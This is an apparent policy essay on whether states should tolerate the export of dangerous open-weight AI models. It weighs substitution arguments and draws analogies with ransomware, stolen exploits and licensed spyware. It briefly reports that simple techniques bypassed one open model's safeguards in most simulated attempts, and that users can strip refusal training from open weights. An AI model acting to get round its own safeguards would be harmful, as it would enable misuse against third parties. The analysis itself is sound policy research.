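A government that allows the export of a dangerous model can argue that refusing would protect nobody, because foreigners would soon get an equivalent from another supplier. This is a claim about the release's replaceability, the degree to which the same harm would occur without it. If other suppliers would cause 90% of the 30 units of foreign harm in the earlier example anyway, the release adds only 3 units. The state's decision then causes less of the harm that comes back to it, so its net gain from releasing rises from 2.3 to 3.65.

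The defence that someone else would release the model anyway holds only if an equivalent exists or is on its way, will arrive soon, and will reach the same people who would misuse the released model. Some of these conditions can be true without the others, and people who use the defence often give evidence for only one.

### What counts as an equivalent

Developers already use this kind of reasoning. Before OpenAI published gpt-oss in 2025, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues compared it with existing models, including the open Chinese models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). They gave more weight to what the model would add to existing dangers than earlier OpenAI releases had, because a developer can do so little after publishing the weights.

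The comparison is sensible, but Tse and colleagues note that most evaluations still don't make it systematically. Similar benchmark scores don't show that one model can substitute for another, because safeguards affect what people can get from a model. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, report that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts, and that the same techniques failed against Anthropic's safeguarded Claude models. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, so they have an interest in the result. But if they are right, a criminal whose requests Claude refuses can't use it as a substitute for GLM-5.3, even if Claude is more capable at hacking.

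A more capable closed model doesn't replace an open release for people who can't get past its safeguards. Their only substitute would be another open model, or a hosted one with weak safeguards.

### How soon the next one arrives

In October, the research group Epoch AI estimated that open models trailed the best closed ones in cyber capability by six to seven months (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). On Epoch's index, GLM-5.3 scored 160, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave only to trusted defenders in April, scored 165, and the best closed models in October scored 171. Some of these scores rest on only a few tests.

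In July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. But AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* warns that the gap doesn't predict how quickly open models will match the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. The two groups use different tests, so their figures don't show that the gap grew between July and October.

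*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open model's lag in general capability by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached its score. By this measure, on December 3, 2026, the best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

Whether someone else would release a similar model depends more on the gap between Chinese and American open models than on the gap between open and closed models. If Moonshot alone held back a model, another Chinese company might publish a similar one within weeks. But if Beijing restricted such models, it could stop all Chinese companies at once. The model could then be much harder to replace, because the replacement would have to come from abroad.

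By Raschka's figures, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind the closed frontier when Moonshot published its weights on November 4, and Ergo was 175 days behind at its release. If American open models stay as far behind as Ergo was, one will match K3.1 Pro about 111 days after Moonshot's release, in late February 2027. That is soon enough to weaken the case for restricting K3.1 Pro, but long enough for attackers to do a lot of damage and for defenders to fix a lot of software.

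### Who is still waiting after a year

Some people can get a substitute much sooner than others. Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race* observes that a state such as China may already have powerful closed models, while smaller groups may depend on open ones. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models this difference mathematically.

Commey gives each group a substitute-acquisition rate, λ, which describes how quickly it would find an adequate substitute if the developer withheld the model. The rate combines every route the group has, including theft, developing its own model, buying access through a middleman and downloading a foreign release. Commey assumes that the rate stays constant over time, so the average wait is 1/λ years and the probability that a group still has no substitute after t years is e<sup>−λt</sup>.

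Suppose the model would give a group q units of useful capability. Immediate release gives the group all of q, but some of that only replaces what it would have found elsewhere. Commey's Proposition 2 says that release adds

q × e<sup>−λt</sup>

to the group's expected capability at time t. The table uses Commey's baseline rates, with t at one year and q set to 1 for every group. The rates are illustrative assumptions and don't come from data.

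| Group | Rate (λ) | Average wait | Chance of a substitute within a year | What release adds at one year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated attackers | 0.95 | 1.05 years | 61% | 0.39 |
| Defenders | 0.70 | 1.43 years | 50% | 0.50 |
| Opportunists with no other source | About 0 | Very long | About 0% | Nearly 1 |

Sophisticated attackers, such as a state agency or a well-funded criminal group, gain the least from a release because they would probably have found a substitute anyway. Defenders gain more. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai used a similar argument when it launched GLM-5.3, saying that small security teams and open-source developers needed advanced cyber tools too. Opportunists, who would attack only if it were easy, gain the most.

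The advantage for defenders is also fragile. Commey's baseline assumes the model is slightly more useful for attack (q = 1.10) than for defence (0.95), which narrows the gap to 0.43 for attackers against 0.47 for defenders. If defenders find substitutes faster than attackers do, release helps attackers more. In one of Commey's examples, with substitution rates of 1.5 for defenders and 0.2 for attackers, release adds 3.7 times as much for attackers as for defenders.

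### Why faster attackers don't settle the matter

Commey doesn't conclude that release is better. For that, the good done by what defenders gain would have to exceed the harm done by what both kinds of attacker gain, plus the harm from being unable to take the model back. Leaving irreversibility aside, if a unit of capability does as much good with defenders as it does harm with sophisticated attackers, release improves security on balance only when a unit does less than about a ninth as much harm with opportunists. That could be true if opportunists are few and clumsy, but nobody has measured it.

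The full model adds other benefits of openness, such as privacy and competition, and compares four policies. With the baseline values, the best policy is to give selected defenders the AI model first and publish it after 1.72 years. Immediate open release with safeguards is a close second, followed by keeping the AI model under controlled access, and then open release with minimal restrictions. Commey cautions against treating 1.72 years as a recommendation, partly because the full model allowed a delay of at most two years.

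Open release with safeguards did best in 43.6% of 2,048 combinations of assumptions, and controlled access did best in 18.3%. These percentages aren't probabilities, and they change a lot with the range of assumptions. When Commey widened the range, controlled access did best in 32.3% of combinations, almost as often as open release with safeguards.

Commey's calculation also counts harm and benefit wherever they occur. A self-interested government is more like the private laboratory in Commey's model, which Commey notes may release too much if other people bear the harm from misuse.

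### Where the rates come from

The model assumes that each group's rate is fixed and independent of the others, with no common shocks or learning between groups. But a public release is a common shock. Once one state allows it, everyone can get that capability on the same day, and developers elsewhere can build on the weights to produce the next model sooner. Commey recognises this outside the mathematics, noting that DeepSeek's release of R1 in January 2025 made it easier for several groups to find a substitute and shortened any advantage an American company could gain by withholding a model.

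Whether someone else would release the model anyway matters most for opportunists. They can't steal weights or train a large model, so the rate at which they would otherwise get an equivalent depends almost entirely on whether another supplier publishes one. Suppose they would wait 111 days on average for an American equivalent of a Chinese model. Their rate would be about 3.3 a year, and the Chinese release would add only 0.04 to their expected capability after a year. If the Americans decided not to publish, the rate would fall towards zero and the Chinese release would add nearly 1.

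The result also depends on when it is measured. With the same 111-day wait, the release adds 0.44 after three months. A government that looks only at the one-year figure will miss most of the harm done while people would otherwise have been waiting.

### When every supplier uses the same excuse

Suppose three states have equivalent models, and releasing any one of them would do 30 units of harm. Releasing all three would do no more harm, because attackers need only one. If all three states release their models, each can truthfully say that its own release added no harm given the other two, even though the three releases together did 30 units.

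In this example, unlike the earlier two-state game, restraint can look pointless even if no state gains from releasing. Any of the three could prevent the harm if the other two held back, but each assumes the others will release. So the excuse is weakest when several states are still deciding, because each state's predicting that the others will release helps make it true.

A state that publishes a dangerous model supplies it to other countries and may also weaken their willingness to restrict their own models, because people there can cite the release as an argument against restriction. In June 2026, for example, Uren argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that freely available models had made the dispute over restricting Mythos irrelevant.

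The excuse also applies to each release in a series. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that small increases in risk can compound into a large one even if each release looks acceptable. If every new model adds 5% to the harm that people could do with the previous one, twelve releases add about 80%. A reviewer who compares each model only with the latest one on the market would approve all twelve. Also comparing each model with a fixed starting point would show the total increase.

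Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, makes the stronger argument that restriction by one country can make things worse. He thinks that people who lose access to open models will turn to informal channels and less supervised providers. He cites the smuggling of at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, and a survey in which 69% of organisations knew or suspected that employees were using prohibited AI tools.

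This is good evidence that people look for ways around restrictions, but not that they find an equivalent of the most dangerous model. Gomes also recommends safeguards in the chips that run the models, with international institutions to oversee them, rather than releasing everything without conditions.

### When the defence is sound

The defence is strongest when an equivalent is already public, the same people can use it, and the state had no part in its release. Holding back another model with the same capability then prevents little harm and may deprive defenders of a useful tool. For example, after the release of GLM-5.3, a government elsewhere could reasonably allow a model that was no better at hacking, no cheaper to run and no easier to misuse than GLM-5.3.

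Cost can be the hardest of these to match. AISI estimated that one long run in a simulated network cost $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although V4-Pro didn't get as far into the network. Hardware also matters. Commey notes that Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips to run Kimi K3. Many more people could use a model with the same abilities if it ran on one chip.

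The defence that someone else would release an equivalent model anyway creates a problem for an asymmetric policy, even when the defence is sound. If anyone can download an equivalent, people in the releasing state may be able to download it too, and the ban at home then protects them from very little. The government can justify both the ban and the export only if it can keep the foreign equivalent out of the country. A government that allows an open internet would have to explain why its own people need protection from a model when it says an equivalent is already available to everyone.

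### Letting the leaders find the dangers

A state whose companies are behind has another argument for allowing open releases. The Chinese experts who spoke to Webster expect new dangers to appear first in the leading closed models, most of which are American. If they are right, a fast follower can see those dangers in time to stop its own releases. It could also learn from the American response and allow a release with specific safeguards instead of blocking it.

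This is hard to reconcile with the claim that foreigners can already get an equivalent. A fast follower relies on a period when the dangerous capability is confined to a closed model, and its own open release ends that period.

Mythos Preview did provide a timely warning. Anthropic announced the model's hacking abilities in April, four months before Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. Z.ai delayed the weights for security work but still released them.

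People also learn only part of a model's danger while it stays closed. Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview showed what the model could do for skilled defenders, but only an open release would show what thousands of criminals would do with a similar model and no safeguards.

The evidence so far is mixed. Lambert had argued that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos had leaked in April, since little seemed to change in the month after GLM-5.3's release. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), written after a wave of serious vulnerability disclosures in October, he largely stood by that view but was nervous about it, and thought "fine" might understate the disruption ahead.

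The months between April and GLM-5.3's release may also partly explain why so little happened. Fasano and colleagues say that trusted defenders used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software during their head start. Commey has a formula for the chance that selected defenders put their protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. With the baseline rates, that chance is about 60% for a six-month head start and 9% for two weeks, the delay that Z.ai announced.

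Fixes to common software help people everywhere, including in countries whose security teams never had access to Mythos, but only once users install them. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an experiment in which GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks before the updates reached users. It did this for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

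## Offensive cyber tools tolerated if home is spared

A state can tolerate dangerous exports without licensing them. Ransomware gangs use malicious software to lock victims' files until the victims pay. For years Russia mostly left these gangs alone as long as they attacked only foreigners. The gangs could spare Russia because they chose their own victims. When hacking tools have spread beyond their makers, the new owners have had no such reason to spare the country the tools came from.

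### Malware that avoids former Soviet states

Ransomware developers often supply their software to "affiliates", who break into the victims' networks and share the ransom. When the REvil gang was recruiting affiliates in 2019, its spokesman forbade them to install the software anywhere in the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet countries that includes Russia (Krebs on Security, 2019).

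Other gangs built the rule into the software. DarkSide, the ransomware behind the May 2021 attack on the American fuel company Colonial Pipeline, carried a list of countries to avoid. It checked a computer's language settings and shut down if they matched a country on the list. Krebs on Security (2021) reports that many other strains make a similar check. Schneier on Security's *Adding a Russian Keyboard to Protect against Ransomware* (2021) repeats the suggestion that people elsewhere could protect their computers by adding a Russian keyboard layout.

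Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, found that more than 90% of the ransom money it could link to major strains since 2020 went to strains with code meant to spare CIS countries, SC Media reports. This figure doesn't measure how much of the money went to Russia, because a gang elsewhere could use the same software or copy that code.

The usual explanation is that the gangs wanted to avoid the local police. Schneier quotes Krebs as saying that Russian authorities generally don't investigate one of their own for cybercrime unless a victim inside the country files an official complaint. If a gang has no victims in Russia, there is no one to file one. Territorial scope clauses in AI law have much the same effect, since the authorities respond to harm at home and have no routine reason to look at harm abroad.

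### The REvil arrests

In January 2022, Russia's domestic security service, the FSB, announced that it had broken up REvil after a request from the United States. Eight people faced charges, according to SecurityWeek. Russia invaded Ukraine a few weeks later, and outsiders began to doubt that the cases would reach court.

Russian courts eventually sentenced eight members of the REvil ransomware gang. In October 2024 a court sentenced four of them to between four and a half and six years, including time already spent in custody. In 2025 a court convicted the other four of financial fraud and computer crimes and sentenced them to five years. CyberScoop's *Russian court releases several REvil ransomware gang members* reports that their victims were mainly American, and that the court released them immediately because it counted the sentence as served.

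Russia has made more arrests since then. In May 2024, police forces from several countries launched Operation Endgame against ransomware operators, money launderers and the servers they depend on. *Dark Covenant 3.0* (2025), a report by the American threat intelligence company Recorded Future, says that Russian agencies responded with high-profile arrests and seizures of their own, after a long period of almost never interfering. Recorded Future believes Moscow gives up the criminals it can spare and protects the groups that are useful to it. SecurityWeek's summary of the report dates this shift to 2023, so Operation Endgame can't have started it, though it may have sped it up.

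### Policy, corruption or lack of capacity

The REvil arrests are strong evidence against the idea that Russia left the gangs alone because it couldn't catch them. So are the lists of countries to avoid, since criminals would be unlikely to give up a whole region of potential victims if they thought its police were helpless. Inability may still explain some of what happened later, because a Russian prosecutor needs evidence from America to convict someone of robbing an American company, and cooperation between the two countries largely collapsed after the invasion. But Washington was already pressing Moscow to act in 2021, when cooperation was still possible.

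Corruption is more plausible. Recorded Future's *Dark Covenant*, the first report in the series, describes well-established but diffuse ties between cybercriminals and individual officials, mostly in the police and intelligence services. These ties rest on "spoken and unspoken agreements". An officer who takes a gang's money has a reason to protect the gang whatever the Kremlin wants. Bribery alone doesn't easily explain why so many separate gangs followed the same geographical rule, though it might if the protection they paid for ended as soon as a Russian complained.

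The third explanation is that the state tolerated the gangs as a matter of policy. Foreign governments have mostly made a cautious version of this claim. After the Colonial Pipeline attack, President Biden said there was no evidence that the Russian government was involved, but that Russia had some responsibility to deal with the attackers. A few allegations go further, such as the US Treasury's 2019 statement that the leader of another gang, Evil Corp, had worked for the FSB. Recorded Future writes that Russian services recruit talented hackers and "look the other way when activity aligns with state aims". This claim is an inference from who gets arrested and who doesn't, and nobody has published an order to that effect.

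The most likely explanation combines corruption and policy. Officials habitually acted only on domestic complaints, which gave the gangs immunity by default, some officials made money from it, and the state later began deciding more deliberately whom to protect. From at least January 2022, the state's conduct meets the standard for knowing tolerance, because officials knew what the gangs were doing, had shown that they could stop them, and left most of them in business. Under UN norms, states should not knowingly let such attacks come from their territory.

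Russia's tolerance of the gangs also resembles an asymmetric release policy on all three conditions. The gangs used a capability abroad that they would have been arrested for using at home, the state punished its domestic use because it did harm, and the state had the power to act. The main difference is that Russia tolerated attacks, while a state that lets a developer publish a model tolerates the supply of something with many legitimate uses.

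In terms of the earlier formula, the gangs kept the return share close to zero by choosing foreign victims, so only a penalty could make tolerating them a net loss for Russia. Western countries imposed sanctions and brought charges, but mostly against the criminals. If Recorded Future is right, Moscow relieved the pressure at little loss to itself by sacrificing the least useful gangs. A government under pressure over dangerous AI exports could similarly block one notorious model and let the others through.

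### EternalBlue

The US National Security Agency (NSA) found a flaw in Microsoft Windows and built a tool, later known as EternalBlue, to exploit it. The agency kept the flaw secret so that it could go on using the tool. In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue online. Microsoft had released a fix the month before, but many organisations hadn't installed it.

On May 12 somebody used the stolen tool to launch WannaCry, a program that spread by itself between computers and demanded a ransom. Johnson (2017) reports in *Here's one tally of the losses from WannaCry cyberattack* that it reached 200,000 to 300,000 computers in at least 150 countries. The head of KnowBe4, a Florida security firm, put the damage from the first four days at over $1 billion, an early guess from someone whose company sells protection against such attacks. The US government blamed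 North Korea that December.

NotPetya followed on June 27. Russian military intelligence built it to cripple Ukraine and introduced it through accounting software that Ukrainian businesses used to file their taxes. *Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020) describes how it then spread through the Ukrainian offices of multinational companies into their networks around the world. NotPetya looked like ransomware, but the attackers kept no record of the codes that would have unlocked the files. They had targeted one country about as precisely as a self-spreading program allows, yet the damage still reached Russia, where the oil company Rosneft was among the victims.

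Crosignani and colleagues collected the costs that eight listed companies reported:

| Company | Home country | Reported cost ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Merck | United States | 670 |
| FedEx | United States | 400 |
| Maersk | Denmark | 300 |
| Mondelez | United States | 180 |
| Reckitt Benckiser | United Kingdom | 117 |
| Nuance | United States | 92 |
| Beiersdorf | Germany | 43 |
| WPP | United Kingdom | 15 |
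| **Total** | | **1,817** |

The four American companies bore about 74% of these costs, and companies from three American allies bore the rest. The list greatly overstates the share of the total harm that fell on the United States and its allies, because it leaves out Ukrainian and Russian companies, and private firms, hospitals and government agencies everywhere. Worldwide damage is a better basis for comparison, and estimates put it at up to $10 billion, according to CyberScoop's *US charges Russian GRU officers for NotPetya, other major hacks*. The four American companies' costs come to about 13% of that, and all eight companies' costs to about 18%.

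Both percentages are rough. FedEx's loss, for example, came through TNT Express, its European subsidiary. The count also leaves out losses to the companies' customers, which Crosignani and colleagues estimate at a further $7.3 billion. It is unclear how much of that the $10 billion includes. Even so, 13% is well above the 5% return share in the earlier example.

Some of the harm doesn't show up in company accounts. Heritage Valley, a health system in Pennsylvania with two hospitals, lost patient histories and laboratory records. According to the US Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged*, Heritage Valley went about a week without the computer systems it needed for surgery, cardiology and radiology, and almost a month without its administrative ones.

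It is hard to say how much of this damage EternalBlue added, because NotPetya could also spread using stolen passwords. It collected them from a computer's memory with a tool already common among hackers. After infecting one machine without Microsoft's fix, it could use the passwords it found there to get into machines that had the fix. Without EternalBlue, the attack might have been smaller, but it would probably still have happened.

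The US government chose to keep the flaw behind EternalBlue secret, which exposed Americans as well as foreigners. It never chose to release the tool, so the case isn't an example of an asymmetric policy. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, said WannaCry showed once again the harm that governments can do by hoarding software flaws. US officials replied that they disclose most of the flaws their agencies find, and in November 2017 the White House published its rules for deciding which ones to keep secret, as Fortune (2017) reports.

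### The Trenchant executive

The NSA lost EternalBlue in a security breach. More recently, the American contractor L3Harris Trenchant lost tools to theft by one of its own managers. The company finds unknown flaws in software and builds tools to exploit them, which it sells to intelligence agencies in the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Between 2022 and 2025 Peter Williams, an Australian who became the company's general manager during that time, stole eight components of such tools. He sold them to Operation Zero, a Russian broker whose customers include the Russian government, under contracts worth up to $4 million.

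Internal controls did little to stop Williams, partly because he was in charge of them. The FBI told Trenchant in October 2024 that some of its tools had reached a foreign broker. The cybersecurity newsletter Zero Day reports that the company had Williams oversee the internal investigation, and that he kept stealing during it. The investigation ended with the company firing one of his subordinates.

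Williams pleaded guilty in October 2025, and in February 2026 a judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison. The US Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* reports that he also had to forfeit $1.3 million, a house and luxury goods. On the same day, the US Treasury imposed sanctions on the broker. Prosecutors wanted him to repay $35 million to Trenchant and its parent company, but in May 2026 the court set the amount at $10 million.

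Williams's lawyer argued that he had sold only the tools he thought "least likely to create harm", and that prosecutors couldn't show he knew the broker would resell them to a government. Even if that is true, Williams had no say over who used the tools next. According to prosecutors, a buyer could have used them to get into millions of devices around the world, including in the United States.

The history of another set of tools shows how far such a resale can go. In March 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) described a powerful kit for breaking into iPhones, which three very different groups had used during 2025:

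- in February, a customer of a commercial surveillance vendor used parts of it in highly targeted operations;
- in the summer, a suspected Russian espionage group planted it on Ukrainian websites, where it attacked only selected visitors from one area;
- by the end of the year, criminals operating from China had put it on fake financial websites to steal cryptocurrency, and it attacked vulnerable iPhones wherever their owners were.

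*US military contractor likely built iPhone hacking tools used by Russian spies* (Franceschi-Bicchierai, 2026) cites two former L3Harris employees who said that Trenchant had developed at least part of the kit. Williams may have been the source, but that is speculation, and Google says it is unclear how the kit changed hands. Regardless of who built the kit, whoever held it chose the targets, and the group that wanted money had no reason to limit its attacks to one country.

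### China's rules on reporting flaws

China has tried to keep knowledge of unpublished security flaws from leaving the country. Its *Provisions on the Management of Network Product Security Vulnerabilities*, in force since September 2021, require companies to report flaws in their products to the industry ministry within two days of learning of them. People who discover a flaw may not give unpublished details to foreign organisations or individuals, except the company that makes the product. In December 2021 the ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had reported a severe flaw in Log4j, a widely used software tool, to the American foundation behind it without promptly telling the ministry.

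Unlike an asymmetric release policy, these rules restrict the export of dangerous information and give the state first access to it. That doesn't necessarily make foreigners safer. A product's maker can still learn of a flaw and fix it, but foreign security firms can't warn their customers in the meantime, and the Chinese state learns early of flaws its own hackers could use. Microsoft suggested in 2022 that the rules had probably contributed to Chinese state hackers' increased use of previously unknown flaws.

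The rules also fit awkwardly with open release. Suppose a researcher in Beijing uses GLM-5.3 to find a flaw in a Korean company's software. The researcher may tell that company but not a security firm in Seoul. Yet the security firm or a criminal can download GLM-5.3 and look for the flaw. Under the October 2026 draft, the developer of a similar model would probably get an automatic licence to publish it, so China would control the export of individual flaws more tightly than the export of a system for finding them.

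### Sparing the home country with open weights

A developer could try to copy DarkSide's list of protected countries by training a model to refuse to attack computers in the developer's own country. If the weights are open, users could remove this safeguard like any other. The gangs' rule held because the software's suppliers had reason to fear the Russian police and could cut off any affiliate who broke the rule. A publisher of open weights doesn't know who has downloaded them and can't cut anyone off.

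A hacker in the releasing state who downloaded the model might still attack only foreigners for fear of the local police, and the state could go on tolerating that. But a gang in another country wouldn't have to worry about those police, and might attack the releasing state's hospitals and banks as readily as anyone else's. The state's tolerance of attacks on foreigners would then no longer keep the harm away from its own people.

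Hosted access would allow something closer to the Russian arrangement, because a provider that can see each request could block attacks on domestic systems and ignore those on foreign ones. Some users would disguise their targets, but the provider could close the accounts of those it caught. The filter would also be unusually clear evidence of what the provider knew, since someone would have had to write down which countries it protected. If the government had asked for the filter, it could hardly claim to have overlooked the risk to foreigners.

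The Trenchant case suggests that even a small group of approved users can include someone who leaks. A state that restricts a model to vetted companies and allied agencies has to trust everyone with access to the weights, including the people who would investigate a theft. A state that publishes the weights abroad avoids this problem only by giving the model to everyone Williams might have sold it to.

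Stolen hacking tools also become much less useful over time. Microsoft's fix closed the flaw behind EternalBlue on every computer that installed it, and the iPhone kit doesn't work against Apple's latest software. But a model that can find new flaws remains useful to attackers after each fix. Defenders can also run it on their own software and repair what it finds, which makes it more useful to them than EternalBlue was, provided they fix the flaws before attackers exploit them.

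## Spyware sold under state licence

Spyware companies, unlike ransomware gangs, usually need a government's permission to export. Commercial spyware breaks into a phone, often through a flaw the phone's maker doesn't know about, and copies messages, photos and location data or turns on the microphone. Some products work without the owner clicking on anything. Vendors generally say they sell only to governments, for use against terrorists and serious criminals.

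The Carnegie Endowment's *Why Does the Global Spyware Industry Continue to Thrive?* (2023) counted at least 74 governments that bought spyware or digital forensics tools from private companies between 2011 and 2023. Of these, 44 were autocracies. Israel was the leading exporter.

A signed export licence is much better evidence of a state's intentions than Russia's habit of leaving ransomware gangs alone, because the state has permitted the sale, not just tolerated it.

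### Israel's approval of each sale

The best-known spyware is Pegasus, made by the Israeli company NSO Group. Under a 2007 law, NSO needs one licence from Israel's defence ministry to market Pegasus abroad and another to export it.

The licences have served Israeli diplomacy too. The New York Times reported in January 2022 that Mexico and Panama voted more favourably to Israel at the United Nations after they got Pegasus. The newspaper also reported that the ministry once declined to renew Saudi Arabia's licence because of abuses. NSO could then no longer maintain the Saudi system, which began to fail. After the crown prince phoned Prime Minister Netanyahu, the ministry renewed the licence. Israel also refused to let Ukraine buy Pegasus, reportedly to avoid angering Russia.

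Diplomatic favours like these are part of G, the earlier formula's term for the gain from releasing abroad. The state itself receives them, so the officials who are supposed to check a customer's record have a reason to overlook it.

### The phones that Pegasus leaves alone

NSO has said that its foreign customers can't use Pegasus against phones with American or Israeli numbers. This restriction resembles the list of protected countries in the DarkSide ransomware, except that the vendor imposes it on its customers.

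The exclusion of American numbers was a choice, not a technical limit. According to the New York Times, NSO demonstrated to the FBI a version called Phantom that could attack American numbers, and Israel had agreed to let NSO sell it only to US agencies.

Because the exclusion is based on phone numbers, it also fails to protect Americans who use foreign ones. In December 2021 Reuters reported that attackers had used NSO's spyware on the iPhones of at least nine US State Department employees who were based in Uganda or worked on matters related to the country. Their phones had foreign numbers. NSO said it had cut off the customers concerned while it investigated.

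NSO blocked British numbers as well, after it learned that agents of Dubai's ruler had hacked the phones of his former wife and her lawyers in England. Countries seem to get this protection when they can make serious trouble for NSO or Israel, and a journalist in Mexico can't count on it.

Israelis had less protection from their own police. In January 2022 the newspaper Calcalist reported that police had used Pegasus on citizens, including protest leaders, without court orders. A government inquiry found no evidence that police had, without a warrant, hacked the people Calcalist named, but found that police spyware had collected more information than the law allowed.

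Israel therefore only partly fits the definition of an asymmetric release policy. Only government agencies may use Pegasus, whether at home or abroad, but the checks on its use differ. In Israel a court is supposed to approve each target, while for an export the ministry approves the customer, who then chooses the targets.

### Blacklisting and the shorter list of buyers

In November 2021 the US Commerce Department put NSO on its Entity List, so American companies needed a licence to supply it with technology. The blacklisting nearly bankrupted NSO, according to the Carnegie Endowment.

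Later that month, Calcalist reported that Israel had cut the list of countries to which its companies could sell cyber tools from 102 to 37. The new list left out Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Mexico. In December the defence ministry rewrote the declaration customers must sign. Under the new version, customers could not treat criticism of a government as terrorism or serious crime, and Israel could have a violator's system disconnected.

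Journalists and researchers had been reporting abuses of Pegasus for five years by then. The timing suggests that American pressure, rather than those reports, led the ministry to act, although the ministry never said so. The penalty, P, worked roughly as the formula assumes. It fell on a company, but it also threatened an industry the state valued and the state's relationship with its closest ally.

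Carnegie found the rest of the spyware industry largely unscathed, with governments turning to other vendors, and particularly to a product called Predator. Mazzetti, Bergman and Stevis-Gridneff report in *How the Global Spyware Industry Spiraled Out of Control* that the US Drug Enforcement Administration was secretly using another company's spyware. Gee (2024), in *After Pegasus Was Blacklisted, Its CEO Swore Off Spyware*, describes a web of cybersecurity ventures involving NSO's former chief executive, Shalev Hulio, and his old colleagues.

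### Greece's licences for Predator

Predator comes from Intellexa, a group of companies from several countries that Tal Dilian, a former Israeli intelligence officer, put together. Lighthouse Reports' *Flight of the Predator* describes how Dilian bought Cytrox, the Hungarian and North Macedonian start-up that had developed Predator, and made a marketing deal with the French firm Nexa. He worked from Cyprus until 2019, when he showed a reporter a van full of surveillance equipment and the Cypriot police opened an investigation. He then moved to Athens, where he needed export licences from the Greek foreign ministry.

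Greece's intelligence service could lawfully wiretap phone calls, but the use of spyware such as Predator was illegal in the country, according to Global Voices' *The Greek spyware scandal* (2022). Yet on November 15, 2021, the foreign ministry issued two export licences for Predator. A ministry spokesman confirmed the licences to the New York Times, which named Madagascar as a destination, according to a summary of the report by iGuRu, a Greek technology site.

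In 2023 the deputy foreign minister acknowledged in a radio interview that Greece had licensed an export to Sudan as well. He said the export had nothing to do with the civil war there. Homo Digitalis, a Greek digital rights group, cited his remarks alongside journalists' earlier finding that a plane linked to Dilian had delivered surveillance technology to a Sudanese paramilitary force in May 2022.

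A licence should mean that somebody examined the sale. The ministry's own internal inquiry in 2023 found little sign of it, judging by a parliamentary question that 14 opposition MPs submitted in June 2026. Their account of the inquiry includes the following:

- the ministry licensed exports by Intellexa and Krikel, a Greek firm that worked with it, on the day of the request or the day after, unlike other exports;
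- the office of the senior official who signed the licences had told staff, orally, to avoid delays and simplify the procedure;
- the staff handling the requests lacked the training to recognise the dangers of such products;
- the department knew that the product was spyware, and one employee called exporting it entirely legal.

The MPs rely partly on press reports and on a lawyer for Predator's victims, and they probably chose the most damaging passages. But if their account is broadly right, Greece was granting automatic licences under a law that required a real review, apparently because senior officials applied pressure and staff were untrained. China's October 2026 draft would openly offer automatic licences for publishing model weights.

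### How closely Greece fits the definition

Greece's policy in late 2021 comes closer to an asymmetric release policy than any of the AI rules in China, Europe or the United States. Greek law restricted the spyware because it violates people's privacy. The same product violates privacy just as much in Madagascar, but the ministry granted export licences that it could have refused.

The restriction at home is the weak point, because Greek law protected private communications in general but did not yet ban the sale of spyware. Parliament banned such sales in December 2022, after Predator had turned up on the phones of Greek journalists and politicians. Reuters' *Greek parliament approves spy operations reforms* reports that the law made it a crime to sell or possess spyware and raised private use from a misdemeanour to a felony. The law passed by 156 votes to 142, according to SecurityWeek.

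The Greek law allowed state agencies to use spyware under a presidential decree, but no government had issued the decree when the Venice Commission, a Council of Europe body that advises on constitutional law, examined the question. On paper, Greece had closed most of the gap by banning the trade at home instead of only refusing licences. A company in Athens could hardly export a product that it was a crime to possess there, but a group with companies in several countries could still sell it from one of the others.

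The ministry may also have gone beyond permitting sales of Predator to promoting them. According to the MPs, a Greek newspaper reported in June 2026 that the ministry had issued certificates vouching for Predator's performance, to help Intellexa sell it in Sudan, Madagascar and Ukraine. One was reportedly a "Government User Certificate", which would be awkward for the government because it denies that any Greek agency used Predator.

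### The Greek court cases

On February 26, 2026, an Athens court convicted Dilian and three others of illegally accessing information systems and violating the privacy of communications. One of them, Yiannis Lavranos, owned the Greek firm that bought Predator, according to ICIJ's *Greek court convicts Intellexa founder Tal Dilian, three others in wiretapping scandal* (2026). The court sentenced each of the four to more than 126 years. According to Human Rights Watch's *Greek court finds spyware executives guilty* (2026), the law capped this at eight years because the offences were misdemeanours, and the court suspended the sentences pending appeal. The appeal begins on December 11, 2026 (Parapolitika).

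The 87 victims in the case included the chief of the armed forces and a serving foreign minister, whose ministry licensed the exports. According to The Press Project's *Prosecutor refuses to reopen Predator wiretapping scandal file*, the judge's 1,930-page decision asked prosecutors to investigate possible espionage and seven more executives.

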